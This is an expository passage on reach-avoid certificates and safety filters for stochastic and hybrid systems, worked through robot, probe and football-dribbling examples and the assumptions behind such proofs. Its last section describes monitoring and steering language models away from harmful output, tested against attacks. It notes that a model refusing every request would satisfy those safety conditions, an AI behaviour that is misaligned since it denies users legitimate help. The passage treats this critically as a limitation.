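A filter has fewer chances to intervene if the controller can act only at certain moments. A footballer dribbling a ball, for example, controls it only when kicking it. *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Xia and Cosner, 2026) studies such systems. Between contacts, the state follows a stochastic differential equation with no control input. At a contact, the input determines the probabilities of the possible next states.

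Between contacts, Xia and Cosner's certificate V meets the same conditions as Neustroev and colleagues' continuous-time certificate, with β = 1 and a constant ζ, so the flow condition is again GV(x) ≤ −ζ. Xia and Cosner add a jump condition, which requires that at every contact outside the target where V(x) < α, the expected value of V just after the contact is at most its value just before.

V may stay constant on average at a contact because it falls during the motion between contacts. The bound on the probability of safe arrival is the same as without contacts, and the average time until the system reaches the target or V(x) ≥ α is at most V(x₀)/ζ.

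This reasoning would fail if infinitely many contacts could occur in a finite time, like the ever shorter bounces of an idealised ball. Researchers studying deterministic systems commonly assume that this never happens, but Xia and Cosner prove that it doesn't. They require every contact to send the system away from the contact surface by a minimum distance or at a minimum speed, and they limit the drift and noise that could bring it back.

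The jump condition can also filter the inputs that a base policy proposes. At each contact, the filter keeps the proposed input if it does not raise the expected value of V, and otherwise uses an input known to satisfy the condition. The guarantee then holds for any base policy.

Xia and Cosner's first example tests how many of the states with a high enough chance of safe arrival a certificate misses. A probe drifts among three discs of debris and has to reach the top, bottom or right edge of a rectangle. If it reaches the left edge, a recovery system puts it back, but 10% of the time the recovery fails and leaves the probe inside a disc. They compute the true probability of safe arrival by solving its differential equation on a grid, then compare the states where this probability is at least 80% with those where the certificate proves that it is. The certified region lies inside the true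 one and covers 93.6% of its area.

Coverage falls from 95.2% when the required probability is 60% to 89.5% when it is 95%. At the 80% requirement, a certificate built from the exact solution covers 99.2%, so most of the loss comes from the limited set of functions in the search. The verifier also found two defects that checks at grid points had missed, and Xia and Cosner corrected them. This example has no input to choose, so it tests the certificate but not the filter.

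The guaranteed time limits can be very loose. For a hopping robot that must lose excess energy, the certificate proves a success probability of at least 90%, and 99.97% of 6,000 simulated runs succeeded. They took 13.8 contacts on average, while the guaranteed upper limit on that average is 1,144.

In the dribbling example, a ball has to travel 16 metres past three obstacles, with random errors in the speed and direction of each kick. V combines the distance from the ball's predicted stopping point to the target, a penalty for passing close to obstacles, and the time until the ball stops. The base policy aims every kick at the target and ignores the obstacles. The filter keeps a kick only if

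- the ball's path stays at least 0.6 metres from every obstacle,
- its stopping point is at least 1.2 metres from every obstacle in the worst case,
- the expected value of V falls by at least 0.005.

Otherwise, it tries combinations of four speeds and 25 directions. Among those that keep both distances, it picks the one with the largest expected decrease in V.

The base policy hit an obstacle in 68 of 200 simulated episodes. With the filter, the ball reached the target in all 200 without a collision, and the filter replaced about 60% of the kicks. The certificate guarantees success with a probability of at least 95.1%.

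Xia and Cosner did not test a filter that checks only safety, so the fall from 68 collisions to zero doesn't show how much checking progress helps. The two distance rules could prevent the collisions by themselves. The third rule keeps the ball from going back and forth across open ground forever.

### What the guarantee presupposes

All of these proofs are about a model. They hold for the real system only if the state includes everything relevant, the model's error has a known limit, the designer has specified the target and the unsafe set correctly, and the controller knows the state accurately enough.

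**The state.** A certificate assumes that the state and the input, together with any modelled disturbance, determine what happens next. Suppose the delivery robot's state includes its position but not whether the doors are open. The certificate proves that V falls along a route through an open door. If someone closes the door, the robot either stops in front of it or drives into it, even though the verifier checked that position. The proof doesn't cover the closed door because the state has no variable for it.

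A certificate proved for a model may not hold for the real system if the model is inaccurate. For the scalar system with next state 0.8x and target |x| ≤ 0.1, the certificate V(x) = |x| falls by at least 0.02 at each step outside the target. If the real next state is 0.8x + 0.03, a run from x = 1 approaches 0.15 and never reaches the target. If the error is only 0.01, V still falls by at least 0.01 at each step until the run reaches the target. In general, if the model's prediction is off by at most e and V changes by at most L_V per unit of distance, the verifier must check for a decrease of ε + L_V·e in the model to guarantee a decrease of ε in the real system. Verifying a decrease of only 10⁻⁷, as for the docking spacecraft, therefore guarantees a decrease in the real system only if the model error is tiny.

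*Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* includes a margin of this kind for the error of its learned model and the error from dividing time into steps. However, it measures the learned model's error only at grid points, so the margin is too small if the error is larger between them.

A certificate for a random system depends on the probabilities in the model. The exponential certificate for the marker on the line proves a 99.6% chance of reaching 0 before 10, assuming 70% of moves are downwards. If only half are, the true chance is 80%.

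If the target or the unsafe set is specified incorrectly, the mathematics can still be correct, but it proves the wrong property. If the target includes the corridor outside the ward, the robot may stop there with the medicine still on board. If the designer forgets to mark a glass wall as unsafe, the certified route may pass through it. A verifier can't find these errors by checking the inequalities, because they take both sets as given.

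**State estimates.** The scalar system could come from the dynamics xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ with the policy u = −0.2x. If the sensor always reads 0.2 too low, the policy uses x − 0.2 in place of x, and the system settles at x = 0.2. This is outside the target, but the sensor reads 0.

Checking at run time whether V falls can reveal some of these failures. In a deterministic system, if V falls by less than ε on any step before the system reaches its goal, the model or the state estimate is wrong. But this check would not detect the faulty sensor, because its reading shrinks by exactly the factor 0.8 at every step, as the model predicts.

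### Reachability for language models

Recent work applies the same ideas to language models, where these assumptions are much harder to meet. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025), the state is a latent embedding, a list of numbers inside the network that represents the text so far. The unsafe set contains harmful responses. The value of a state is the lowest score that the rest of the response will reach, where a score of zero or less means harm. The paper uses this value to monitor a model and steer it away from harmful responses.

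This definition resembles the value functions of control theory, but the value depends on words the model has not yet produced, so a monitor that warns in advance has to predict that value. The prediction can be useful even if it is not a proof.

*BarrierSteer* (2026) trains classifiers to recognise unsafe hidden states and uses them as control barrier functions. In tests with four families of language models and ten kinds of attack, it substantially reduced the share of attacks that succeeded. The evidence for its safety is experimental. Even if steering keeps the hidden state where the classifier marks it as safe, the classifier may be wrong about which states lead to harmful text. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) also relies on a learned predictor, a value function for avoiding failure that it approximates with reinforcement learning.

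None of these three methods has a target set, so a language model that refused every request could satisfy their safety conditions, like the robot that never leaves its dock. *BarrierSteer* therefore measures usefulness separately, on general-knowledge and school-mathematics benchmarks, and reports that steering preserves it. This is a test result on those benchmarks, and the barrier condition does not guarantee that the model stays useful on other questions.
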